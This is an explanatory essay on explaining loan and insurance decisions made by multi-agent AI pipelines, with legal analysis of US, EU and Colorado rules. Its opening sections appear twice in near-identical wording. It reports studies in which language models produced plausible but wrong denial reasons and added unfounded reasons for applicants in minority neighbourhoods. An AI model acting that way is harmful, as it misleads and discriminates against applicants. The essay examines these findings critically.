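# Giving Reasons for Decisions Made by Several AI Agents Together

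## What a reason is, and why several agents make it harder to give one

When a company turns someone down for a loan, a job or an insurance payout, that person usually wants to know why, and in some settings the law entitles them to an answer. A US creditor that denies credit must send an adverse action notice, which discloses the "principal reasons", meaning the main factors behind the denial. This is manageable when one loan officer or one scoring formula decides. Companies now also give such work to pipelines, in which components pass outputs to one another and together produce one decision about a person. A component may be a scoring model, a fixed rule, or an agent, which runs on a language model and reads documents, uses tools or writes a judgment. Explaining a pipeline's decision requires reasons that are true of how the whole pipeline reached it and that the person can use.

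A hypothetical lender's pipeline has five components. An intake agent reads the applicant's income from her documents. A credit model estimates how likely she is to repay, and a fraud model gives the application a score between 0 and 1. A language-model underwriter reads the results and writes a recommendation. The fifth component is an override, a fixed rule that denies every application with a fraud score of 0.90 or more, regardless of the other results.

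One applicant earns $3,200 a month. The intake agent misreads this as $2,300, and the underwriter recommends denial for insufficient income. Her fraud score is low, so the rule does not apply and the recommendation stands. Any income of $2,800 or more would have got her the loan.

The lender's notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason, but the applicant's income is sufficient. The intake agent misread it, and the underwriter received a figure of 2,300, which it found too low. The notice describes the underwriter's step correctly, and a test of the underwriter alone would confirm this, because raising the figure would change the recommendation. But nothing in the notice indicates the intake error, so the applicant will probably conclude that she should earn more or borrow less, when she only needed to have someone check her payslip again.

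### Pipelines already in use

Banks and insurers today run systems similar to the invented lender. TD (2026), the Canadian bank, announced in May that its agents now prepare applications for mortgages and home equity credit lines. They classify the client's documents, extract the key figures, calculate income, check the numbers against some of the bank's policy requirements, look for discrepancies and write a memo for a human underwriter. In early results, this took less than three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026), some of the documents arrive as blurry phone photos. The bank's developers have the model pass arithmetic, such as turning a pay stub into a yearly income, to a rules-based tool, which guards against calculation errors but not against misread digits.

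Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian system of seven agents, launched in July 2025, that handles insurance claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Separate agents check the customer's coverage, the weather on the day and signs of fraud. Another works out the payout, and an audit agent summarizes all their decisions for an employee, who decides on payment. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It also describes a German pet insurance operation in which software reads the invoices and models check them against the policy. That operation processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no human involved.

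A human makes the final decision in both the mortgage and the food-spoilage systems, which matters for accountability. But the human works from a summary that agents wrote, so the reasons for the decision may still come from the agents. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who broadly approved of the mortgage project, told American Banker that people who check AI output can get bored and miss things. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

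### Causes, reasons and justifications

Someone who asks "Why was I denied?" may be asking for a cause, a reason or a justification. A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. The misreading is a cause, because the applicant would have received her loan without it. For the purposes of a notice, a reason is a consideration on which the decision rested, in this case that the income on file was too low for the loan. No person or component at the lender used "the payslip was hard to read" as a ground for denial, so a notice that lists only grounds will leave it out, even if the lender is honest.

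*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes a justification, which is an argument that the decision is right given the laws, norms and circumstances, from an explanation, which identifies the features the AI used. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, for whether the model should be used at all on the whole population it decides about. The lender could meet that broader standard, with a sensible income requirement and an underwriter that is accurate over thousands of files, even though this applicant lost a loan because two digits were swapped.

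A reason can also sound right but be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing two qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. It writes what a person would write about such a decision, but nothing ties that text to how the model made this one. They thought such an explanation might be the worst case when there are legal consequences, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying text for the model's reasoning.

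Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A compliance officer who reads 500 notices and finds every one sensible has therefore measured only their plausibility. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct outputs, even though every explanation would be false.

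Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text and the purposes of the US rules on credit notices require faithful explanations. Language models make it easy to produce explanations that are merely plausible. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compared the denial codes that several language models assigned to real mortgage applications with the codes the lenders had assigned. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either, was between 0.21 and 0.40, depending on the model and the group of applicants. This comparison doesn't test whether the models were faithful to their own processing. But a lender that decided by other means and then asked such a model for the reasons would mostly be sending out the wrong ones.

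### What the person needs reasons for

People use reasons to correct errors, to contest a decision, to do better next time, and to expose or deter discrimination. Most of these uses appear in an influential 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. As *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) summarizes it, an explanation should help someone understand the decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would have to change to get a different decision. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) suggested similar uses, including catching errors and exposing discrimination in the screening of job applications. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Participants also saw that an explanation might show there was nothing to appeal.

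These purposes call for different information. To correct the error, the applicant needs the value that the pipeline used. "We recorded your monthly income as $2,300" would have prompted her to call the lender immediately. To improve a later application, she needs to know what would change the result, which researchers call recourse. This usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, such as "if your income had been this much higher, you would have got the loan". The lender could truthfully tell her that another $500 a month would have been enough. But she earns $3,200, so she would aim for $3,700, although $2,800 would do. Huang and Grote make the general point that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. I would add that the wording matters a good deal, since "at least $2,800 a month" would have made her suspicious at once.

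## What a reason is, and why several agents make it harder to give one

When a company turns someone down for a loan, a job or an insurance payout, that person usually wants to know why, and in some settings the law entitles them to an answer. A US creditor that denies credit, for example, must send an adverse action notice that discloses the "principal reasons", meaning the main factors behind the denial. This is manageable when one loan officer or one scoring formula decides. Companies now also make these decisions with pipelines. A pipeline is a set of components that pass outputs to one another and together produce one decision about a person. A component may be a scoring model, a fixed rule, or an agent, which runs on a language model and reads documents, uses tools or writes a judgment. To explain a pipeline's decision, someone has to find reasons that accurately describe how the whole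 pipeline reached it and that the person can use.

A hypothetical lender's pipeline has five components. An intake agent reads the applicant's income from her documents. A credit model estimates how likely she is to repay, and a fraud model gives the application a score between 0 and 1. A language-model underwriter reads the results and writes a recommendation. The fifth component is an override, a fixed rule that can set the decision regardless of what the other components produce. It denies every application with a fraud score of 0.90 or more.

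One applicant earns $3,200 a month. The intake agent misreads this as $2,300, and the underwriter recommends denial for insufficient income. Her fraud score is low, so the rule does not fire and the recommendation stands. She would have got the loan with any income of $2,800 or more.

The lender's notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason, but the applicant's income is sufficient and the intake agent misread it. The reason is correct for the underwriter's step, because the underwriter received 2,300 and found it too low. Testing the underwriter alone would confirm this, since raising the figure would change the recommendation. The notice doesn't mention the misreading, so the applicant will probably conclude that she should earn more or borrow less, when she only needed to have someone check her payslip again.

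### Pipelines already in use

The invented lender resembles systems that banks and insurers run today. TD (2026), the Canadian bank, announced in May that its agents now prepare applications for mortgages and home equity credit lines. They classify the client's documents, extract the key figures, calculate income, check the numbers against some of the bank's policy requirements, look for discrepancies and write a memo for a human underwriter. In early results, this took less than three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026), some documents arrive as blurry phone photos. The bank's developers have the model pass arithmetic, such as turning a pay stub into a yearly income, to a rules-based tool, which guards against calculation errors but not against misread digits.

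In insurance, Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian system, launched in July 2025, for small claims over food that spoiled in a power cut. Some of its seven agents check the customer's coverage, the weather on the day and signs of fraud. Another works out the payout, and an audit agent summarizes all their decisions for an employee, who decides on payment. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, which also describes a German pet insurance operation where software reads the invoices and models check them against the policy. That operation processed 49.7% of its claims fully automatically in 2025.

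A human makes the final decision in both the mortgage and the food-spoilage systems. This matters for accountability, but the reasons may still come from the agents, because the human works from a summary they wrote. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who broadly approved of the mortgage project, told American Banker that people who check AI output can get bored and miss things. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

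### Causes, reasons and justifications

Someone who asks why the lender denied the loan may want a cause, a reason or a justification. A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. The misreading was a cause, because without it the applicant would have got her loan. For the purposes of a notice, a reason is a consideration the decision was based on, here, that the income on file was too low for the loan. No person or component treated "the payslip was hard to read" as a ground for denial, so a notice that lists only grounds will omit it, even if the lender is honest.

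A justification is an argument that the decision is right. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which states which features the AI used, from a justification, which states why the decision is right given the laws, norms and circumstances. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" more broadly, for whether anyone should be using the model at all on the whole population it decides about. The lender could meet that broader standard, with a sensible income requirement and an underwriter that may be accurate over thousands of files, and this applicant would still have been denied a loan because two digits were swapped.

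Reasons can also sound right but be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a separate text generator that learns from explanations humans have written. It writes what a person would write about such a decision, but nothing ties that text to how the model made this one. They thought such an explanation might be the worst case when there are legal consequences, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the text beside it for the model's reasoning.

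Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. So a compliance officer who reads 500 notices and finds every one sensible has measured only their plausibility. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct outputs, but none of the explanations would reflect how the model worked.

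Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text and the purposes of US credit law require lenders to give faithful reasons. Language models make it easy to produce reasons that are plausible but not faithful. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compared the denial codes that language models assigned to real mortgage applications with the codes the actual lenders had assigned. Jaccard similarity, the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged between 0.21 and 0.40, depending on the model, the state and the group of applicants. The models' codes may have been faithful to the models' own processing, which this comparison doesn't test. But a lender that made its decisions some other way and then asked such a model for the reasons would often give applicants the wrong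 ones.

### What the person needs reasons for

People use reasons to correct errors, contest decisions, do better next time, and expose or deter discrimination. Part of this list comes from a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. As *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) summarizes it, an explanation should help someone understand the decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would have to change for a different outcome. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) named similar uses, including catching errors and exposing discrimination in job application screening. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

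These purposes call for different information. To correct the error, the applicant needs the value that the pipeline used. "We recorded your monthly income as $2,300" would have prompted her to call right away. To improve a later application, she needs recourse, a change she could make that would alter the decision. This is usually given as a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the result would differ if some input were different. The lender could truthfully tell her that another $500 a month would have been enough. But she earns $3,200, so she would aim for $3,700, although $2,800 would be enough. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactuals are generally an inefficient way to detect errors in data. The wording still matters a good deal, because "at least $2,800 a month" would have made her suspicious at once.

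Contesting a decision means challenging one that has already been made, while recourse is about getting a different decision in the future. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving the person information that provides a sufficient basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. An applicant may contest wrong figures, but she may also accept every fact on file and object to how the lender used them. Developers have to show that a model is reliable in general, but the applicant has to find the mistake in her own case, using only the information in the notice.

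A single notice works worst as a protection against discrimination. Having to put its reasons in writing may make a lender reconsider bad ones, but the applicant sees only her own letter. *Hidden in the Reasons* tested models on pairs of applications that were identical except that one was in a mostly White neighborhood and the other in a minority one. The models added reasons in the minority-neighborhood version, and most of these were not reasons the real lender had cited. Each added reason could look ordinary on its own, so the problem shows only when the two versions are compared.

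### What a chain of components adds

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build and use multi-agent systems at one large technology company. They note that existing tools for explaining AI were built largely for systems without agents, and that with several agents it is hard to trace how one influences another or where an error began. Some of these problems appear in the lender's five components.

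The component that writes the most may not be the one that decides. If the applicant's fraud score is 0.93, the override denies her whatever the underwriter thought. The underwriter's well-written memo about her income is still in the file, but it had no effect on the denial. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar case in a hiring experiment, where an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate discuss a résumé. Before they start, a fixed check fails any résumé whose skill list contains fewer than 10% of the skills the job posting requires. It stopped 203 of 600 test applications, so in those cases there was no conversation to summarize. For the rest, another fixed rule turns the agents' scores into a pass or a fail. A rejected candidate who got a summary of the conversation would be reading about a component that didn't make the decision.

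Now suppose the fraud score is 0.93 and the underwriter also recommends denial. Removing either one would still leave a denial, so neither passes the obvious test of a cause, that the outcome would have been different without it. The standard measures of faithfulness give conflicting results here. Under comprehensiveness, which Shanklin and colleagues describe, deleting the inputs an explanation cites should greatly reduce the model's support for its output. Under sufficiency, keeping only those inputs should reduce that support very little. When either of two grounds would produce the denial alone, an explanation that cites only one does perfectly on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness. If the notice mentions only the applicant's income, she can fix it, reapply and be denied again.

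Errors pass from one agent to the next and become harder to detect along the way. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. They shifted amounts by 15 to 40%, a range that includes the lender's misreading, at 28%. A language model acting as auditor, without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the errors just after the first agent and 50.9% in the final text. Wrong dollar amounts went undetected more often than wrong percentages, because a wrong amount can be believable, as 2,300 is. Checking figures against the source only at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 16.2% with the same kind of check after every handoff. The agents ran on small models that are now old, and the task was not lending, so the rates may not carry over, but the advantage of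 checking a figure before another agent uses it probably does.

However, an upstream error doesn't always determine the outcome. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a later agent may correct a mistake it receives, or wrongly override a correct answer. Finding "2,300" in the file therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the misreading is why the applicant was refused her loan.

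Part of the difficulty is that agents pass each other prose. A credit model has a fixed list of inputs, which one can vary separately, but the underwriter reads a memo. In Singh and Pawar's example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes an 8.3% yearly increase, then a sentence about supply chain disruptions, and finally a report that the reviewing agent approves as well structured. At the lender, 2,300 could become "limited capacity to absorb the monthly payment", which leaves the applicant no number to recognize as wrong.

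The same application can also get different results on different runs. Gao and Jiang ran 191 borderline applications through their two-agent screening three times. With GPT-5.5, 28 of them passed in some runs and failed in others; with Claude Opus 4.7, 21 did. A single model call had only 2 and 5 mixed cases, respectively, mostly because it passed so few people. With its cutoff lowered to pass a similar number, it had 15 and 14, and the remaining difference could be chance. Using two agents may therefore explain little of the inconsistency. Still, for about one in seven borderline candidates under GPT-5.5, a truthful explanation of a rejection would have to include that another run might have passed them, which is hard to express in a standard phrase.

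Finally, the components may belong to different firms. A lender can rent its underwriter's language model from one company and buy fraud scores from another, and neither company has to let it inspect the model. Outsiders learn even less; TD's representative declined to tell American Banker which model the mortgage agent runs on. That information would help in weighing the evidence in a file. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that share an underlying model tend to share its blind spots and are less able to correct an error that reaches them. A second agent's reading of 2,300 on the applicant's payslip would be weaker support for the first agent's reading if both ran on the same model.

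## Working out what the person must be told

The invented lender's notice gave only "insufficient income" as its reason, although the intake agent had misread the applicant's payslip. That notice would probably be lawful in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and publishes an official interpretation of them in numbered comments. A lender that follows these comments in good faith has a defense if an applicant sues, so in practice the comments matter almost as much as the regulation.

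### What a US credit notice must contain

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the principal reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The comment doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit scoring system, it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example.

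These instructions can conflict. If six factors contributed about equally to a denial, the lender must either give a list too long to be useful or omit a principal reason. Comment 5 allows several ways of ranking the factors in a score, but the comments don't define "principal".

A reason can also meet the standard when the figure behind it is wrong. Under comment 3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could likewise write just "income" and leave out both the $2,300 it had on file and the $2,800 that would have been enough. Either number would have alerted the applicant to the error. Her lawyer might argue that a misread figure isn't her income, so "income" doesn't describe what the underwriter considered. That reading is possible, but the comments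 don't require a lender to state the figure it used or to check it before giving the reason.

She would have been better off if the intake agent had reported the payslip as unreadable. When a lender lacks the data to decide and the applicant can supply it, the lender may deny the application as incomplete, or send a notice that lists what is missing and gives her time to provide it. That notice would have shown her that the payslip was the problem. Because the agent guessed instead, her incomplete application looked complete. Applicants may therefore benefit more from intake agents that flag doubtful readings than from a reworded denial notice. However, the CFPB doesn't let lenders give "incomplete application" as the reason for a denial when they had enough data to decide.

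### Which component the reasons must come from

Comment 7 is the closest US credit law comes to a rule for pipelines. It applies to lenders that combine a credit score with a judgmental assessment, traditionally made by a loan officer, and requires the reasons for a denial to come from "the component of the system that the applicant failed".

Suppose the invented lender turns its credit model's estimate into a score. Applicants below 600 fail immediately, and those at 700 or above pass. Scores in between fall into what the CFPB calls a gray band, where the score doesn't decide the outcome. The underwriter reads every file that hasn't failed, and for now we can treat it as the loan officer.

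| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| Her credit score is 560 and the lender denies her at once | The credit model, for example her card balances |
| Her credit score is 720 and the underwriter denies her over income | The underwriter only, even if the credit model also used income |
| Her credit score is 650 and the underwriter denies her | Both components, ideally with no more than four reasons in total |
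| Her fraud score is 0.93 and the override denies her | The factor that triggered the automatic denial, under comment 8 |

In the first case, the applicant failed the credit model, so the lender's reasons must come from that model. The lender may not give a reason from the underwriter, even if someone later runs her file through it and gets a persuasive memo about her income.

Comment 7 is harder to apply to the original version of the lender, which has no pass marks. Its underwriter receives the credit score with everything else, so no applicant passes or fails the credit model. Read literally, comment 7 would treat every denial as a gray-band case and require a reason from the credit model, even for an applicant with an excellent score. The lender could reasonably answer that an excellent score isn't a principal reason for a denial. The text doesn't settle the point, so a lender that wants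 to use comment 7 with confidence would do well to give each stage a clear pass mark.

Comment 7 doesn't cover the intake agent, because an applicant can't fail a component that only reads her documents. She failed at the underwriter, whose reason was income, so comment 7 calls for the lender to give "insufficient income" as the reason. The comment doesn't address whether the information that reached the underwriter was correct.

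Comment 8 requires a lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial, and its examples are a bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender and being a minor. An applicant would recognize any of these facts about herself, but a fraud score of 0.93 is another model's output. Comment 8 leaves open whether "fraud score" is specific enough or whether the lender must say what raised it, such as a phone number that also appears on other people's applications.

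Comment 9 suggests that the lender must do more than name the fraud score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they relied on outside information such as a credit report, but the CFPB doesn't accept this disclosure as a reason for the denial. If a lender denied a loan because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice must mention the debts. Naming only the fraud score seems much like naming only the credit report.

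Under the other half of comment 9, which matters even more for pipelines, disclosing the key factors that lowered a credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA either. Lenders that use a score must also disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. But the factors explain the score, and the applicant needs reasons for the denial. Suppose recent inquiries lowered an applicant's score, but the underwriter denied her because of her income. A notice that listed only the inquiries would give the wrong reason for the denial, even though they did lower her score. The same mistake is possible with any component whose output feeds into another.

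The comments are least helpful when an applicant fails two components at once, such as the underwriter and the override. In the CFPB's examples, the stages run in sequence, and failing one ends the process. Comment 8 requires the lender to disclose the fraud factor, but it is unclear whether income was also a principal reason.

### Whether a language-model underwriter is "scoring" or "judgment"

The table treats the underwriter as the judgmental component, which is open to question. Comment 6 requires the reasons in a judgmental system to relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but no person made the decision at the invented lender.

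The definitions elsewhere in Regulation B only partly help. The Federal Reserve's parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) says a credit scoring system evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically". Some of these systems also meet a stricter definition, "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Their developers must have built them from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validated them by accepted statistical methods and kept revalidating them. Any other way of evaluating applicants is judgmental. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that a lender may lawfully automate its decisions with a system that fails the strict test, but the system then counts as judgmental.

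The underwriter probably wouldn't meet the definition. It runs on a general language model, which was trained on a vast range of text and not on a sample of past borrowers. It would therefore count as a judgmental system, even though no person is in it. This result is less strange given the definition's purpose. According to another BankersOnline article, the drafters wrote the definition in the 1970s to control how lenders could use an applicant's age, not to define all credit scoring.

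There is a case for the opposite answer. Comment 4, on scoring, refers to "a credit scoring system" without mentioning the statistical conditions, and any software arguably works mechanically. The argument is stronger if the underwriter gives each file a number and the lender applies a cutoff than if the underwriter writes a page of prose.

The answer matters less for the notice than one might expect. ECOA and Regulation B apply to every method of evaluating credit, as the official interpretation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) confirms, and comment 2 requires accurate reasons under all of them. The word "reviewed" in comment 6 creates a risk. A loan officer reviews only some items in a file, but a language model takes in the whole file, so in a sense it reviews even the facts that had no effect on its recommendation. A lender could exploit this by picking any unfavorable item from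 the file and calling it the reason. Comment 2 rules that out by requiring the reason to be a factor the lender actually considered. A lender that can show which facts changed the underwriter's recommendation should be safe under either label.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they used algorithms too complex for them to understand. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against choosing the closest phrase from its sample form when that phrase didn't reflect the actual reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

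The withdrawal removed the clearest official statement that complexity is no excuse, but the circulars only explained duties already in the regulation and its comments. Those duties remain, and comments 2 and 4 make no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender that can't find out why its pipeline denied an applicant is still not allowed to guess at the reasons it gives her.

In April 2026 the CFPB made a larger change to Regulation B. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the new rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, and the CFPB's comments on notices are still in place.

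The change still affects how much the notices have to accomplish. Under the effects test, a lending practice could be illegal if it harmed one group more than others without enough justification, even if nobody intended it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an account by consumer lawyers who oppose the rule, says the test had been in Regulation B since 1977. Lenders now have less reason under federal rules to compare results between groups, and a single notice can't replace those comparisons. Greenberg Traurig notes, however, that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act.

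### The European Union

In the EU, the applicant could get much more than a US notice gives her, but she would usually have to ask. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the data that companies hold about them and, for automated decisions, to get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

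A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this was untrue, because the information CK received suggested very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. If the court was right, the explanation CK received did not describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

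The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described, the company had to explain the difference. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from this duty, but a formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The invented applicant could then learn of the $2,800 threshold and so suspect an error.

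She could also find the error more directly by asking to see her data. The judgment separates the right to an explanation from the right to see one's data and check that it is correct. An income figure that an agent extracted from her payslip is data about her, so she should be able to see the 2,300.

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to reveal more, saying its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Because this must be done case by case, Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

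The judgment clearly covers decisions that involve two firms. The operator turned CK away, but Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation because it had produced the score. The judgment builds on the court's 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, that ruling treats producing a score as an automated decision in itself if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person. Otherwise, each firm could claim that the other was responsible for explaining the decision. A lender's fraud-score supplier might likewise owe the applicant an explanation of its own score, in which case she would have two companies to ask.

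How the judgment applies to several components is less certain, because both cases were about a single score. "Procedure" is a broad enough word to cover a chain of five components, but the court rejected a full account of every step and didn't say how a company should choose which steps to explain. The right to an explanation of the logic also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm such as TD, where an employee makes the final decision, could argue that the right doesn't apply. The customer could reply, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the employee draws strongly on what the agents wrote. The strength of that reply would depend on how often employees depart from the agents' recommendations.

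Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone, even if a human was involved. That person may ask the company for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the main elements is useful for pipelines, since those elements may lie outside any one model. The company that uses the system owes the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else. The article adds nothing where other EU law already grants the same right.

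Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list, but those that detect financial fraud are not. If the override denied the applicant because of her fraud score, the lender could argue that Article 86 didn't apply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so companies and applicants should check the current text before relying on that date.

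### Colorado

Colorado has gone furthest toward regulating decisions in which automation plays only a part. The governor signed its new law on May 14, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, replacing a 2024 law that the state never put into practice. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), but they differ widely from Colorado's in whom they cover.

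The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers an automated system if its output is more than a minor factor in a decision about someone's loan, job, insurance or similar opportunity, and affects the outcome. Scores and recommendations count as output, so a system can still be covered when a human signs off on the decision. Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to learn more about the system and the data it used, correct wrong data, and ask for a human review.

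Human review could have caught the error in the invented applicant's file. The law requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and doesn't simply default to the system's output. A reviewer would find the error by comparing the payslip, which is the primary evidence here, with the file, but not by reading only the underwriter's memo. However, a company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The applicant can also have the 2,300 figure corrected, but she couldn't use the same right to change a fraud score, because the law doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions.

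The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would fill in the details. The notice would have to describe the roles of the main system, any human reviewers and any other automated systems. If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the number and the personal data behind it. The notice would also have to include any factors that cause automatic denial. A company that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law, a position similar to the one in the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular.

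These details may change. The department issued a revised draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that several of the draft's provisions still went beyond the law. The Chamber wanted at least a year between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

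Under the draft, credit applicants would be told less than other people. A lender that adds the instructions for finding out more and the explanation of the person's rights to the federal notice would owe no separate Colorado disclosure. It would not have to describe each system's role. An unsuccessful job applicant might learn how an automated score was combined with interviewers' scores, while someone denied a loan could get a short list of reasons and a link. The statute seems stricter, since it accepts the federal notice only if that notice also meets Colorado's disclosure requirements.

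Colorado's law also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology from the decisions it covers, and it doesn't require disclosures that would compromise fraud-prevention programs required by law. If the applicant's fraud score triggered the override, the lender could therefore claim that the law didn't apply to the component that denied her. The lender would still have to disclose the automatic-denial factor under federal comment 8.

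Colorado covers suppliers more thoroughly than the federal comments do. The CFPB addresses creditors that share one notice, for example when an applicant reaches them through the same intermediary. If the notice gives reasons, it must show which creditor each reason belongs to. But a company that sells fraud scores to a lender isn't a creditor, and the comments don't require it to help the lender explain those scores.

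In Colorado, "developers" include companies that make components for use in a covered system. Developers must give the lender the information it reasonably needs for its disclosures, or tell it that they are withholding something. The August draft would also require a company that builds a product from other firms' covered systems to collect the original developers' documentation and pass it on. The draft's example is an application built on other companies' language models.

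A developer owes these disclosures only if it marketed, sold, licensed or otherwise set up its system for use in such decisions. A company that offers a general-purpose language model, and never promoted it or contracted for it to be used in lending, may owe the lender nothing. The lender must still give accurate reasons, and would have to work them out by testing the model from the outside.

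## Selecting the reasons when a single model decides

Reasons are easiest to get from a model that makes the decision by itself. Even then, a credit model may use dozens of facts about an applicant, and many of them will have lowered her score a little, so the lender has to choose which few to put in the notice.

### Points scorecards and the two official methods

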